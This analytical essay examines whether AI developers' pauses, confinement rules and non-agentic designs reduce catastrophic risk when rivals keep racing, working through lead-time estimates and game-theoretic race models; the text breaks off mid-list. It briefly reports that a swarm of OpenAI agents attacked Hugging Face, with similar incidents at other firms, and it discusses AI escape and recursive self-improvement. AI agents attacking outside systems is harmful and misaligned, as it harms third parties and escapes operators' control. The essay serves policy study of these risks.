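# Acting alone or acting together: which AI pauses, confinement measures and non-agentic designs survive when rivals do not follow

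## The three strategies and what one developer's restraint changes

Artificial intelligence companies compete to build the most capable systems, and governments, above all those of the United States and China, treat that competition partly as their own. Many people in the field, including some who run the leading companies, think these systems could do serious harm by helping criminals break into computer networks or build weapons, or by escaping their operators' control. A company or government that takes these risks seriously can pause its work, limit what its systems are able to reach, or build systems that only answer questions. Each of these measures takes time and money, and a rival that does not hold back may build the dangerous system anyway.

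A *pause* stops some or all of the work that makes models more capable, for a set time or until some condition holds. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, announced one on 30 November 2026. The company had planned to start pretraining, the initial stage of training, in November for the model it will build next, but put the start off until January, a delay of six weeks or more. It wants to use the time to work on the model's alignment (how well its behaviour fits what people intend) and to protect its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, from theft. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by January.

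In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable. He argues instead for what he calls *pacing*, which means slowing the growth of capability so that safety work can keep up. The six-week delay is still a short, partial pause, and StanislavKrym (2026) calls it one in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a forum post that reprints the announcement.

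*Confinement* limits who may use a capable system, which tools and networks it can reach, and what work people may use it for. The same November essay gives an example. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable, though staff can use it for safety work. The worry behind the rule is recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI models help build more capable AI models. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the rule almost worthless. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once the loop takes off, so the waits would total 84 days.

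The third strategy is to build a different kind of system. Most leading developers are building *agents*, AI systems that pursue goals by taking actions over many steps. *Non-agentic AI* explains and predicts, with no goals of its own and no power to act. The best-known design is Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025. If a laboratory wanted a new antibiotic, an agent might search the literature, order compounds and run the robots overnight. A non-agentic system would estimate how likely each candidate compound is to kill the bacterium and how uncertain that estimate is, and people would do the rest.

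### Who the actors are, and how far apart they stand

The actors are companies and states, and the difference matters because a state can give orders to the companies on its territory but has no authority above it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in his own name, separates individual restraint, which one actor can carry out alone, from collective restraint, in which several slow down because they influence one another or because an outside authority makes them. He is more hopeful about regulation inside one country than about anything international, though fairly pessimistic about both. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) sets out a plan with the same layers. Anthropic first commits alone to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, then companies in democracies coordinate with government help, and then democratic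 governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three American companies at the front (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) and a changing group of dozens of Chinese companies. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's index in late November 2026, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47.

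A pause uses up a developer's lead time, which index points do not measure. Amodei estimates that the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He has an interest in describing the race as close, because that makes his company's sacrifice look larger, so his figures need an outside check.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single scale and estimates that the top score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. In late 2025, three American models came out within four weeks of each other. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.9. The spread of about four points equals about three and a half months of progress at that rate, which fits "a few months", and the error margins overlap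 so much that even the order is uncertain.

For China, Epoch AI finds an average gap of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of fourteen; its data run to about the end of 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2, which a Chinese company released in December 2025, scored about what Google's best model had scored the previous March. The estimates for 2026 scatter around the same figure:

- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models.
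- In a later assessment CAISI judged another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025.
- On hacking tasks the gap is narrower. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that two leading Chinese models matched American ones released four to seven months earlier, against six to ten months through most of 2025.
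- Epoch AI has the best open-weight models, the kind anyone can download, trailing closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Most of the leading Chinese companies publish their best models this way.

The last figure shows how imprecise these conversions are. Epoch also gives the open-weight gap as eight points, which is about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Amodei's range therefore holds up if read as he wrote it, as a ceiling. A typical gap is near the bottom of the range, and on some measures below it.

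American companies often keep their strongest models in house for months, so comparisons by release date understate their lead; ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to correct for this. All these figures also measure how long ago American models were as good as the Chinese ones are now, whereas a developer thinking of slowing down needs to know how many months a rival will take to reach the leader's current capability. The two numbers are equal only if the rival keeps up its pace, and Ahmed's article raises the possibility that the gap will widen to nine months as export controls on chips and a crackdown on copying take hold.

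### What restraint changes

A developer's restraint most directly makes its own system less likely to cause a disaster. Confinement limits what a faulty system can damage, and a non-agentic design is meant to remove the goals that could go wrong. A pause works less directly, because its benefit depends on what the staff do with the time. Amodei says he saw little sense in the pause that an open letter called for in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He now thinks that an extra year or two spent on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. That may be right, but a year or two is roughly nine to seventeen times as long as the pause his company has announced.

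Restraint also slows a developer down, and how much that matters depends on its lead. Carlsmith distinguishes "burning a lead", where a developer slows down but stays in front, from dropping out of the race, where it slows down knowing that it will fall behind. A six-week delay would use up about a fifth of a seven-month lead over China, but nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival. How much of a lead a country should keep is a separate problem, and apparently an unsolved one. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and getting no clear answer.

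Some forms of restraint give up sales and customers but leave research unchanged. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, Amodei said that Anthropic could have released a chatbot before ChatGPT and chose to wait, with "real commercial consequences". More recently, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and he wrote that this had probably lost it a good part of a lead of several months. That quotation comes by way of Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary. It also makes a fair point about the newer, six-week delay, which outsiders cannot measure because they never saw the original November date. The commentator does believe the date moved, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

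One developer's restraint may also change its rivals' behaviour, for better or worse. Amodei hopes they will copy it. Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy, a commitment to stricter safeguards as models pass set levels of risk, and by his account the other companies followed within a few months. He says new recruits tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and those companies then take an interest in it. The order of events suggests that the others copied Anthropic, but they may have been responding to the same outside pressures. The commitment to embedded evaluators is a clearer case, because OpenAI matched it after Anthropic had made it alone. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes that but still objects to the strategy as a whole, arguing that a company that must stay near the front to set an example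 also pushes everyone else to move faster.

Rivals can also slow down without choosing to. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese companies benefit from following American ones: they train on the outputs of American models, buy older training data cheaply, and skip experiments that others have already run. ChinaTalk estimates that they are six to seven months behind now and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not follow in this way. Computing power explains part of the gap, since the United States has roughly 16 times as much, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. If ChinaTalk's estimate is roughly right, an American slowdown would also slow the Chinese companies, and the lead would shrink by less than the length of the delay. The effect is weaker among the three American leaders, who are almost level and so benefit less from following one another.

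Whether a rival will match a developer's restraint or take advantage of it depends on the rival's incentives. Even before those incentives are clear, the developer's own risk, speed and the rivals' response can be considered together, and how they combine depends on the kind of disaster.

### If any system can cause the disaster

Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of building a system that causes a catastrophe. The numbers are made up for illustration, since nobody knows the real ones. Suppose also that the chances are independent, so one developer's failure doesn't change the likelihood of another's. The probability that all five avoid catastrophe is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 41%.

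If one developer shows restraint and cuts its own risk from 10% to 1%, the chance that no developer causes a catastrophe rises to 0.99 × 0.9⁴, or 0.65, and the total risk falls to 35.0%. The developer has removed nine percentage points of risk from its own system, but the total has fallen by only six, because in many of the cases where its restraint prevents a catastrophe, another developer causes one anyway. If all five developers do the same, the total risk is 4.9%.

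| Developers showing restraint | Total risk if failures are independent | Total risk if all failures have one shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.0% | 10% |
| 1 | 35.0% | 10% |
| 2 | 28.6% | 10% |
| 3 | 21.4% | 10% |
| 4 | 13.5% | 10% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 1% |

In the middle column, each additional careful developer lowers the total risk by slightly more than the one before, from 5.9 points for the first to 8.6 for the last. One developer's care makes less difference when it has many rivals. With twenty developers at 10% each, the total risk is 87.8%, and one careful developer lowers it only to 86.6%. This is one reason it matters whether China has three serious developers or dozens.

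The order in which developers finish doesn't affect the risk in this example, so one developer's restraint can raise the total risk only if it makes the others more dangerous. With five developers, each of the four rivals would have to go from a 10% risk to about 12.1% to cancel the reduction. If one rival copies the restraint instead, the total risk drops to 28.6%.

The right-hand column drops the assumption that systems fail independently. Suppose all the systems share one hidden flaw and so fail together, and restraint protects a developer in nine out of ten of those circumstances. Then one developer's restraint achieves nothing while any other developer remains careless, and the entire benefit comes only when the last developer adopts restraint. Real developers probably fall between the two columns. They use similar training methods, and when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging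 Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, Amodei did not treat it as one company's failure. Similar though less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic. Carlsmith leaves open how closely one developer's alignment failures would correlate with another's.

Misuse, like escaped agents of that kind, is a danger that resembles this example. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, was well below the newest American models at hacking. But its safeguards did not stop it from helping to write attacks, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* noted. A criminal who can download that model does not need the safest one, and a model that is months behind can still be good enough to help with an attack.

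### If only the first to finish matters

Other fears concern the developer that finishes first. In another invented example, two developers are equally likely to finish first, and only the first system counts. The careful developer's system would cause a catastrophe with probability 10%, and the reckless developer's with probability 20%. The total risk is half of 10% plus half of 20%, or 15%.

If the careful developer now shows restraint, its own risk falls to 1%, but the delay cuts its chance of finishing first from 50% to 20%. The total risk becomes 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 20%, or 16.2%. The world is slightly worse off even though the careful developer's system is ten times safer, because the reckless developer now wins four times out of five.

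If *p* is the careful developer's chance of finishing first after it shows restraint, the total risk in percentage points is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 20, or 20 − 19*p*. That equals the original 15 when *p* is 5/19, about 26%, and restraint lowers the total risk when *p* is higher. If the measure doesn't slow the developer, as some kinds of confinement might not, *p* stays at 50% and the total falls to 10.5%. A developer with a long lead can give up some of it and stay above 26%. Even if the careful developer's chance falls to 20%, restraint breaks even when it somehow lowers the rival's risk from 20% to 18.5%.

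This arithmetic applies only if there is one winner, meaning that the first system either causes the catastrophe or ends the race, and later systems add no danger. That could happen if recursive self-improvement turned a lead of a few months into an advantage that nobody could close, or if a state used its system to gain lasting military or political dominance. Carlsmith gives a two-country example in which the probability of extinction is 50% if "you" build superintelligence first and 60% if the competitor does. He grants that if the competitor is certain to rush, there is a strong argument for rushing too. The arithmetic does not fit ordinary misuse, because each additional developer that reaches a dangerous capability adds to the danger. 80,000 Hours expects whatever is worrying about the best American model to appear in China about six months later. For misuse, the table of five developers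 is the better guide.

The careful developer also has to know that it is safer than its rival. Carlsmith lists the belief that one's own development will be safer than the competitor's among the usual reasons for racing, and two rivals can both hold it. Suppose the supposedly reckless rival's risk is really 10%, the same as the careful developer's without restraint. Without restraint, the total risk is 10%. With restraint, and with the same loss of speed as before, it is 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10%, or 8.2%, so the measure that seemed to raise the risk lowers it. If the rival's risk is really 50%, restraint does harm once the careful developer's chance of finishing first falls below about 41%. Whether restraint helps therefore depends on the rival's risk, which is the number the developer is least able to observe.

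## Working out whether a rival will match restraint or exploit it

In the calculations so far, we treated the rival's behaviour as fixed. To predict its response, we need to work out what each side would gain or lose under each combination of choices.

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each either races or shows restraint. The chance of disaster is 20% if both race, 12% if only one does, and 2% if neither does. If there is no disaster, a lone racer gets 90 and the other developer gets 10, and otherwise they split the prize equally. A disaster destroys the prize and costs each developer a further loss, *L*. *L* includes only the harm that developer cares about, which may be far less than the harm to everyone. All the numbers are invented.

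| | The rival shows restraint | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Show restraint | 0.98 × 50 − 0.02*L* = 49 − 0.02*L* | 0.88 × 10 − 0.12*L* = 8.8 − 0.12*L* |
| Race | 0.88 × 90 − 0.12*L* = 79.2 − 0.12*L* | 0.80 × 50 − 0.20*L* = 40 − 0.20*L* |

If the rival shows restraint, doing the same is the better choice when 49 − 0.02*L* is more than 79.2 − 0.12*L*, that is, when *L* is above 302. If the rival races, restraint is the better choice when 8.8 − 0.12*L* is more than 40 − 0.20*L*, that is, when *L* is above 390. So racing is better whatever the rival does when *L* is below 302, matching the rival is better when *L* is between 302 and 390, and restraint is better whatever the rival does when *L* is above 390.

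| *L* | Both show restraint | Race alone | Both race | Show restraint alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47 | 67.2 | 20 | −3.2 |
| 350 | 42 | 37.2 | −30 | −33.2 |
| 500 | 39 | 19.2 | −60 | −51.2 |

Below 302 the game is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 20 each instead of the 47 each would get if both showed restraint. Between 302 and 390 it is an *assurance game*, in which each wants to do what it expects the other to do. Above 390, restraint is the better choice even against a rival that races.

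The remedy depends on the zone. In the prisoner's dilemma at *L* = 100, promises don't work, because a developer that believes its rival's promise gains 20.2 by breaking its own. A penalty on racing of more than 20.2 would make restraint the best reply to restraint, and one above 23.2 would make it the best choice whatever the rival does. The assurance game needs no penalty, but each side must be confident enough that the other will show restraint. At *L* = 350, a developer should show restraint if it thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to do the same. At 310, just inside the zone, the threshold is 89%. Above 390, a developer can show restraint alone, though it still gains a lot if its rival does too.

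In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described a petition from more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, who cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no company could slow down alone. That description fits an assurance game equally well, because in both games the developers prefer joint restraint and lose by slowing down alone. If a company were certain that the others would slow down, it would keep going in a prisoner's dilemma but slow down too in an assurance game, and the petition does not show which it would do.

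The thresholds also depend on how much a lone racer wins. If it won 70 instead of 90, they would fall from 302 and 390 to 126 and 170. A company's *L* may also be low. Shareholders can lose no more than their shares, so a company that cared only about them would count no loss beyond the prize, and its *L* would be zero. But the people who run it presumably value their own lives, which would raise its *L*, and a government should count the lives of its citizens.

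### One race with one winner

The best-known formal model of an AI race has this tension, but only one team can win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives each of *n* teams a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team then picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, and that AI is safe with a probability equal to the team's safety level. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for a team as a disaster, and at *e* = 0 it is as good as the team's own.

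When none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, where *s* is the safety level and *e* is enmity. The cut also adds risk in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. More teams and more enmity both raise this risk.

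Information makes matters worse. The formulas in the paper give these risks when μ is 2:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. But when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams can lower the risk, because a weak and therefore reckless team is less likely to win. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

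Enmity is the payoff gap between winning and losing, divided by the gap between winning and disaster. In the payoff example, where the racer gets 90 and the loser gets 10, enmity is about 0.89 when the loss from a disaster, *L*, is 0, and about 0.18 when *L* is 350. So a developer can have low enmity because it likes its rival or because it greatly fears a disaster. The model's main limit is that each team chooses its safety level only once, so no team can slow down, see what the others do, and change course.

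### When each firm can respond to the other

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. A *safety threshold*, representing the state of alignment research and public preparation, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, both firms face a hazard, which is the chance per year of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard can jump at the threshold and never falls as that firm moves further above it.

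A firm's profit rises at the proportional rate α with its own capability and falls at the smaller rate β with its rival's. Development is free, and a disaster costs the firms only their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the losses to society.

The comparison is between two patterns of behaviour. In the *racing profile*, both firms always go at full speed. In the *pacing profile*, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the firm in front may race a little further before holding back until safety or its rival catches up. When the firms are level with each other and with the threshold, both move at speed *g*. If they are level with each other but somewhat above the threshold, they pause until it catches up. If they are too far above it, they give up and race.

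The constant-hazard case, in which the danger jumps to λ a year above the threshold and stays there, is simple enough to work by hand. When both firms pace, each firm's profit grows at *g*(α − β) with no risk. When both race, it grows at α − β, but they face the hazard λ. With a discount rate of *r*, the values per unit of current profit are:

- both pace: 1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β))
- both race: 1 / (*r* − (α − β) + λ)

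Pacing together is worth more than racing when the hazard rate λ is above (1 − *g*)(α − β). If *g* is 0.5, α is 0.5 and β is 0.3, the threshold is 0.1, or slightly less than a 10% chance of disaster each year. With a discount rate of 0.3, which is high but makes the numbers round, pacing is worth 5. Racing is worth 6.7 if λ is 0.05 and 4 if λ is 0.15.

That comparison identifies the outcome the firms would pick if they could choose together. Whether each would choose it separately is another matter, and it depends on what a firm gets in return for slowing down. When both slow from 1 to *g*, each loses growth of (1 − *g*)α, or 0.25 a year here, but gets back (1 − *g*)β, or 0.15, because its rival has slowed too. A firm that slows while its rival keeps racing loses the whole 0.25. So the model has two cutoffs:

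- If the hazard is below 0.1, racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its own behaviour, and lasting joint pacing is not.
- If the hazard is between 0.1 and 0.25, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above 0.25, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The lower cutoff, (1 − *g*)(α − β), gives the same inequality as the joint comparison because a firm that races away from the threshold sets the frontier itself. It therefore faces the same hazard as if both were racing and earns at least as much, whatever its rival does, so it will defect when racing together is worth more than pacing together. The joint comparison does not determine the upper cutoff, (1 − *g*)α. At a hazard of 0.15, both firms would be better off pacing, but each should race if it expects the other to.

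This middle region is the assurance game again, played over time. In one of the paper's examples, which uses different numbers, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, finds the rival still racing, and resumes racing. It earns 0.3396 per unit of starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had never slowed. That 1.5% reduction seems a fairly small loss for testing a rival's intentions, though a firm with a longer lead would have more to lose.

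Firms can also leave pacing too late. With the hazard at 0.15 and the other numbers as before, two evenly matched firms will pause only if they are no more than about half a year of full-speed progress past the safety threshold. The longest pause they will accept is about a year. If they are further ahead than that, both prefer to race, because waiting would expose them to the danger for too long and sacrifice too much growth. Faster safety work lowers the cutoffs. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, they drop from 0.1 and 0.25 to 0.04 and 0.1.

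Fudenberg and Koh then drop the assumption that each firm can see what the other has built. They suppose instead that a model becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only when its maker deploys it, after a fixed delay. A firm can then race unseen, and it keeps its lead when its rival notices and starts racing too. With the same illustrative numbers, pacing survives delays of up to about 22 months if the hazard is 0.15, about eight months if it is 0.12 and four months if it is 0.11. If the hazard is above 0.25, pacing survives any delay because neither firm is relying on the threat of a response. Such delays are realistic given how long American companies hold models back, and anything that reveals internal models earlier, such as embedded evaluators, makes pacing easier to sustain.

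This seems to contradict the result that information raises the danger, but teams and firms use information differently in the two models. In the earlier model, a team can use what it learns only to decide how much safety to give up before a single race. When firms can keep adjusting, what they learn about each other allows them to respond to a breach.

### Models in which rivals keep racing

Other recent work is much less hopeful. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies two states that could each deploy artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any human intellectual work. Deploying costs *I*. With probability *q* the system is safe and worth *V*, of which the other state gets a share *S*. If it is unsafe, both states suffer the same ruin, *D*. The payoffs are:

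- deploy first: (1 − *S*)*qV* − (1 − *q*)*D* − *I*
- come second: *SqV* − (1 − *q*)*D*

The ruin term is the same in both lines, so it cancels. A state prefers to go first whenever *V* is above *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*q*), however terrible the ruin would be. But deploying is worth doing in itself only when *V* is above (*I* + (1 − *q*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*q*), which does depend on *D*. Tan calls the band between the two values the "suicide region", where states deploy although they expect to lose by it. (Proposition 3 in the paper subtracts the two thresholds in the wrong order, but the equations do imply that the region widens as *D* grows.)

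Tan's main results are not calibrated, so this example uses invented numbers: *I* is 10, *q* is 0.8 and *S* is zero. A state prefers to go first once *V* exceeds 12.5. But deploying is worthwhile in itself only if *V* exceeds 87.5 when ruin is 300, or 162.5 when ruin is 600. If *V* is 100 and ruin is 600, deploying first is worth −50 and coming second is worth −120, so each state rushes to deploy.

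If nobody deploys, however, both get zero, which is better than −50. Tan's comparison leaves out that option because it assumes that once a race has begun, the rival will accelerate by default. *L* cancels because of that assumption and a second one, that the chance of ruin is the same whoever deploys. Suppose that, in the payoff example, a lone racer creates the same 20% risk as two racers. Then *L* does cancel when the rival races, and restraint is never the best reply to racing. But restraint is still the best reply to restraint whenever *L* is above 128. Cancellation therefore removes the cases in which a developer should hold back alone, but the game can still be an assurance game. Tan reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reached a similar result for states that have not yet started to race, finding that mutual restraint becomes stable once the loss from misalignment exceeds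 the first mover's advantage.

The model is more persuasive when each state believes it is the safer one. Suppose a state puts its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 75%, and ruin counts as a loss of 300. Going first then reduces its expected loss by 15. That is more than the cost of deploying, so the state would go first even if the system were otherwise worthless. In this version, the race speeds up as the potential catastrophe gets worse. The previous section's example of a careful developer and a reckless one has the same problem, because each rival can see itself as the careful one.

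Tan argues that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs. One alternative is to share the prize. In the example with ruin set at 300, the loser would need about 46% of the prize before competition stopped pushing the two states to deploy earlier than they would jointly want. Another is to make whoever deploys an uncertified system forfeit collateral worth twice the loss from ruin, though Tan admits nobody could post that much for a truly global catastrophe. Tan also predicts that a limited disaster would not slow the race. Axios reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face attack forced the company to pause its own training, which is slight evidence against that prediction.

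Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks why competing companies go so fast. In Gan's model, three labs each choose once what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. They keep to that share through a takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab usually reaches each level of capability knowing more about safety. A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, and a year's head start multiplies its odds against any one rival by 2.5.

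Gan's measure is how much an extra month of delay must reduce the accumulated hazard before a lab accepts it. If all the labs follow one rule, the answer is just the monthly discount rate, *r*, which is 0.25%. For a lab that competes with *N* − 1 others it is *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π, where κ is how much the prize depends on arriving early and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three labs, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, this comes to about 8.3% a month, in three parts:

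- 0.25% is discounting, the ordinary preference for getting paid sooner.
- 0.50% is the *hazard externality*, which arises because each lab counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds.
- 7.5% is the contest for the prize.

The competing labs put half their computing power into capability research and finish the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximises their joint payoff would lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6%. Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap between these outcomes if it is done before removing the hazard externality and 39% if it is done after, an average of 65%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the average is 44%.

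The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that labs in the model would spend half their computing power on research. The contest term is therefore large because the race is assumed to be very fast, and nobody has measured it in a real market. The fit also fails if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months or the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%.

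If one lab drops to the common rule's level of research, the other two follow only partway, cutting theirs from 50% to 35% of computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, and this reduction is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. When one of three labs slows down slightly, the others slow down too only if the prize is worth more than three times each lab's other value. Otherwise they speed up. With four labs, the threshold is eight times that value.

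Gan's payoff formula also implies that these labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. Measured in units of a lab's value apart from the prize, each lab gets about 1.6 if all three follow the common rule and 2.2 if it races while the other two follow it. If all three race, each gets 0.48. A lab that shows restraint alone gets 0.38, even after its rivals ease off, because its chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1%. The chance of catastrophe rises with the number of labs, from 53% with two to 81% with four or five.

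Gan and Tan disagree with Fudenberg and Koh mostly because the players in their models can do different things. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can observe a rival and respond, and they can bring the danger to zero by staying at the safety threshold. Gan's labs choose one level of effort and keep it, so no lab can make its restraint depend on what the others do. Tan's states take a single irreversible step. A firm that falls behind in Fudenberg and Koh's model earns less but can catch up, whereas a state that comes second in Tan's gets almost nothing, permanently. A developer that can see its rival's progress and expects to compete with it for years is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, while one that expects a single secret sprint to settle everything is closer to Tan's.

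### If one side can win for good

Rivals usually cooperate because they expect to keep meeting, so each can punish the other later for cheating now. The folk theorem in economics shows that this threat can sustain cooperation. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, writes that this requires patient players, a game that continues indefinitely, and the ability of each player to see what the others do. Dasdan argues that these conditions fail in AI development. The strongest reason to think so is that the first developer to reach some level of capability might gain a permanent advantage. It would then have no punishment to fear, and a rival that expected this would cheat first.

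The objection bears on the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model. They show that firms can keep pacing by threatening to race forever after any departure, provided that each prefers pacing to racing at every point. But no firm in their model ever wins outright, so this result doesn't answer the objection. Their model still helps estimate how serious the objection is. A firm that races in secret gains a lead equal to the delay before its rival notices, multiplied by 1 − *g*. If *g* is 0.5 and the delay is eight months, that lead is four months of full-speed progress. The threat won't deter a firm that can win for good with a four-month lead, but if winning takes a two-year lead, the rival has time to respond.

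Above the upper cutoff, firms pace without needing threats, so losing the ability to punish a rival later matters less there. But a permanent victory would also raise the reward for racing, and so raise both cutoffs. The payoff example isolates this effect because it has only one round, so punishment plays no part. If the lone racer takes the whole 100 and leaves nothing, the cutoffs rise from 302 and 390 to 390 and 500, and all three zones remain. If winning for good is worth 300 to the racer, because it brings power over rivals as well as sales, restraint is the best reply to restraint only for a developer that cares enough about disaster to put *L* above 2,150.

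Tan's model in effect formalizes this objection, because the second state's share is close to zero. In Gan's calibration, the result is sensitive to how decisive an early arrival is. If the contest is half as decisive, the labs use 8% of their computing power for research, the takeoff lasts 29 months, and the chance of catastrophe drops from 75% to 49%. If it is twice as decisive, they race as fast as the model allows.

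A lot depends on whether anyone can win the race for good, which is disputed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think it far from obvious that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage over the losers, and argue that cooperation serves the competitors' own interests better than racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states and also explores how self-interest could lead to a moratorium. The race between American companies does not currently look winner-takes-all, because three of them have been within a few months of one another. But that is weak evidence about what will happen if AI systems start to improve themselves quickly.

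### Judging which game is being played

A developer can start by asking what it would do if it knew its rivals would slow down. If it would use the opportunity to get ahead, it is in a prisoner's dilemma, and its talk of wanting others to go first is misleading. If it would slow down too, it should ask what it would do if it knew its rivals would race. Using ranges for the estimates behind these answers helps, because a developer that gets the same answer at both ends of its range doesn't need a better estimate.

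The two sides can have different payoffs, so the rival's choice has to be worked out separately. Suppose one developer's *L* is 500 and its rival's is 100. The rival will race whatever happens and collect 67.2. The first developer should still hold back, since −51.2 is better than −60. Only a penalty or a smaller reward for coming first will change the rival's choice, not proof of good intentions. A rival's *L* is hard to observe, but it depends partly on whether the people who decide would personally suffer from a disaster. Other evidence is whether they believe the danger is real and whether they have already given up money because of it.

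A rival's statements about its plans are poor evidence of whether it will match restraint. Whatever its *L*, it does better when the other side holds back, so it has a reason to promise restraint in all three zones. Actions that slow it down are more informative. OpenAI's decision to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators shows some willingness to follow, but evaluators take up little time, and a company in a prisoner's dilemma might well have agreed to the same. Delaying a large training run would be stronger evidence. So would a rival showing outsiders its unreleased models, because that shortens the time in which it could cheat.

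If a developer believes it is in an assurance game, the strongest reason to doubt this is a rival that speeds up despite good evidence of the developer's restraint, or whose unreleased models turn out to be well beyond what the agreed pace would allow. If it believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma, it should doubt this when a rival sees such evidence and slows down without any penalty forcing it to. This second mistake is harder to discover, because a developer that always races never shows its rival any restraint to respond to. A developer that slowed down alone because it thought this worthwhile whatever its rivals did should reconsider if they respond by putting more computing power into research, since total risk may then fall much less than it expected.

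A rival that catches up is not necessarily exploiting the leader's restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it draws level, and the leader allows this in exchange for cooperation. A rival that keeps racing after it has drawn level, when safety work has not caught up, is cause for worry.

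## Pausing without rivals

A company that pauses without waiting for its rivals has to decide what to stop, for how long, what its staff will do in the meantime and what will end the pause. The danger it is worried about should settle what it stops:

- Stopping pretraining means that a more capable model does not exist yet. This suits a company that can't protect its next model's weights or doubts its alignment methods, but it does nothing about the models the company already has.
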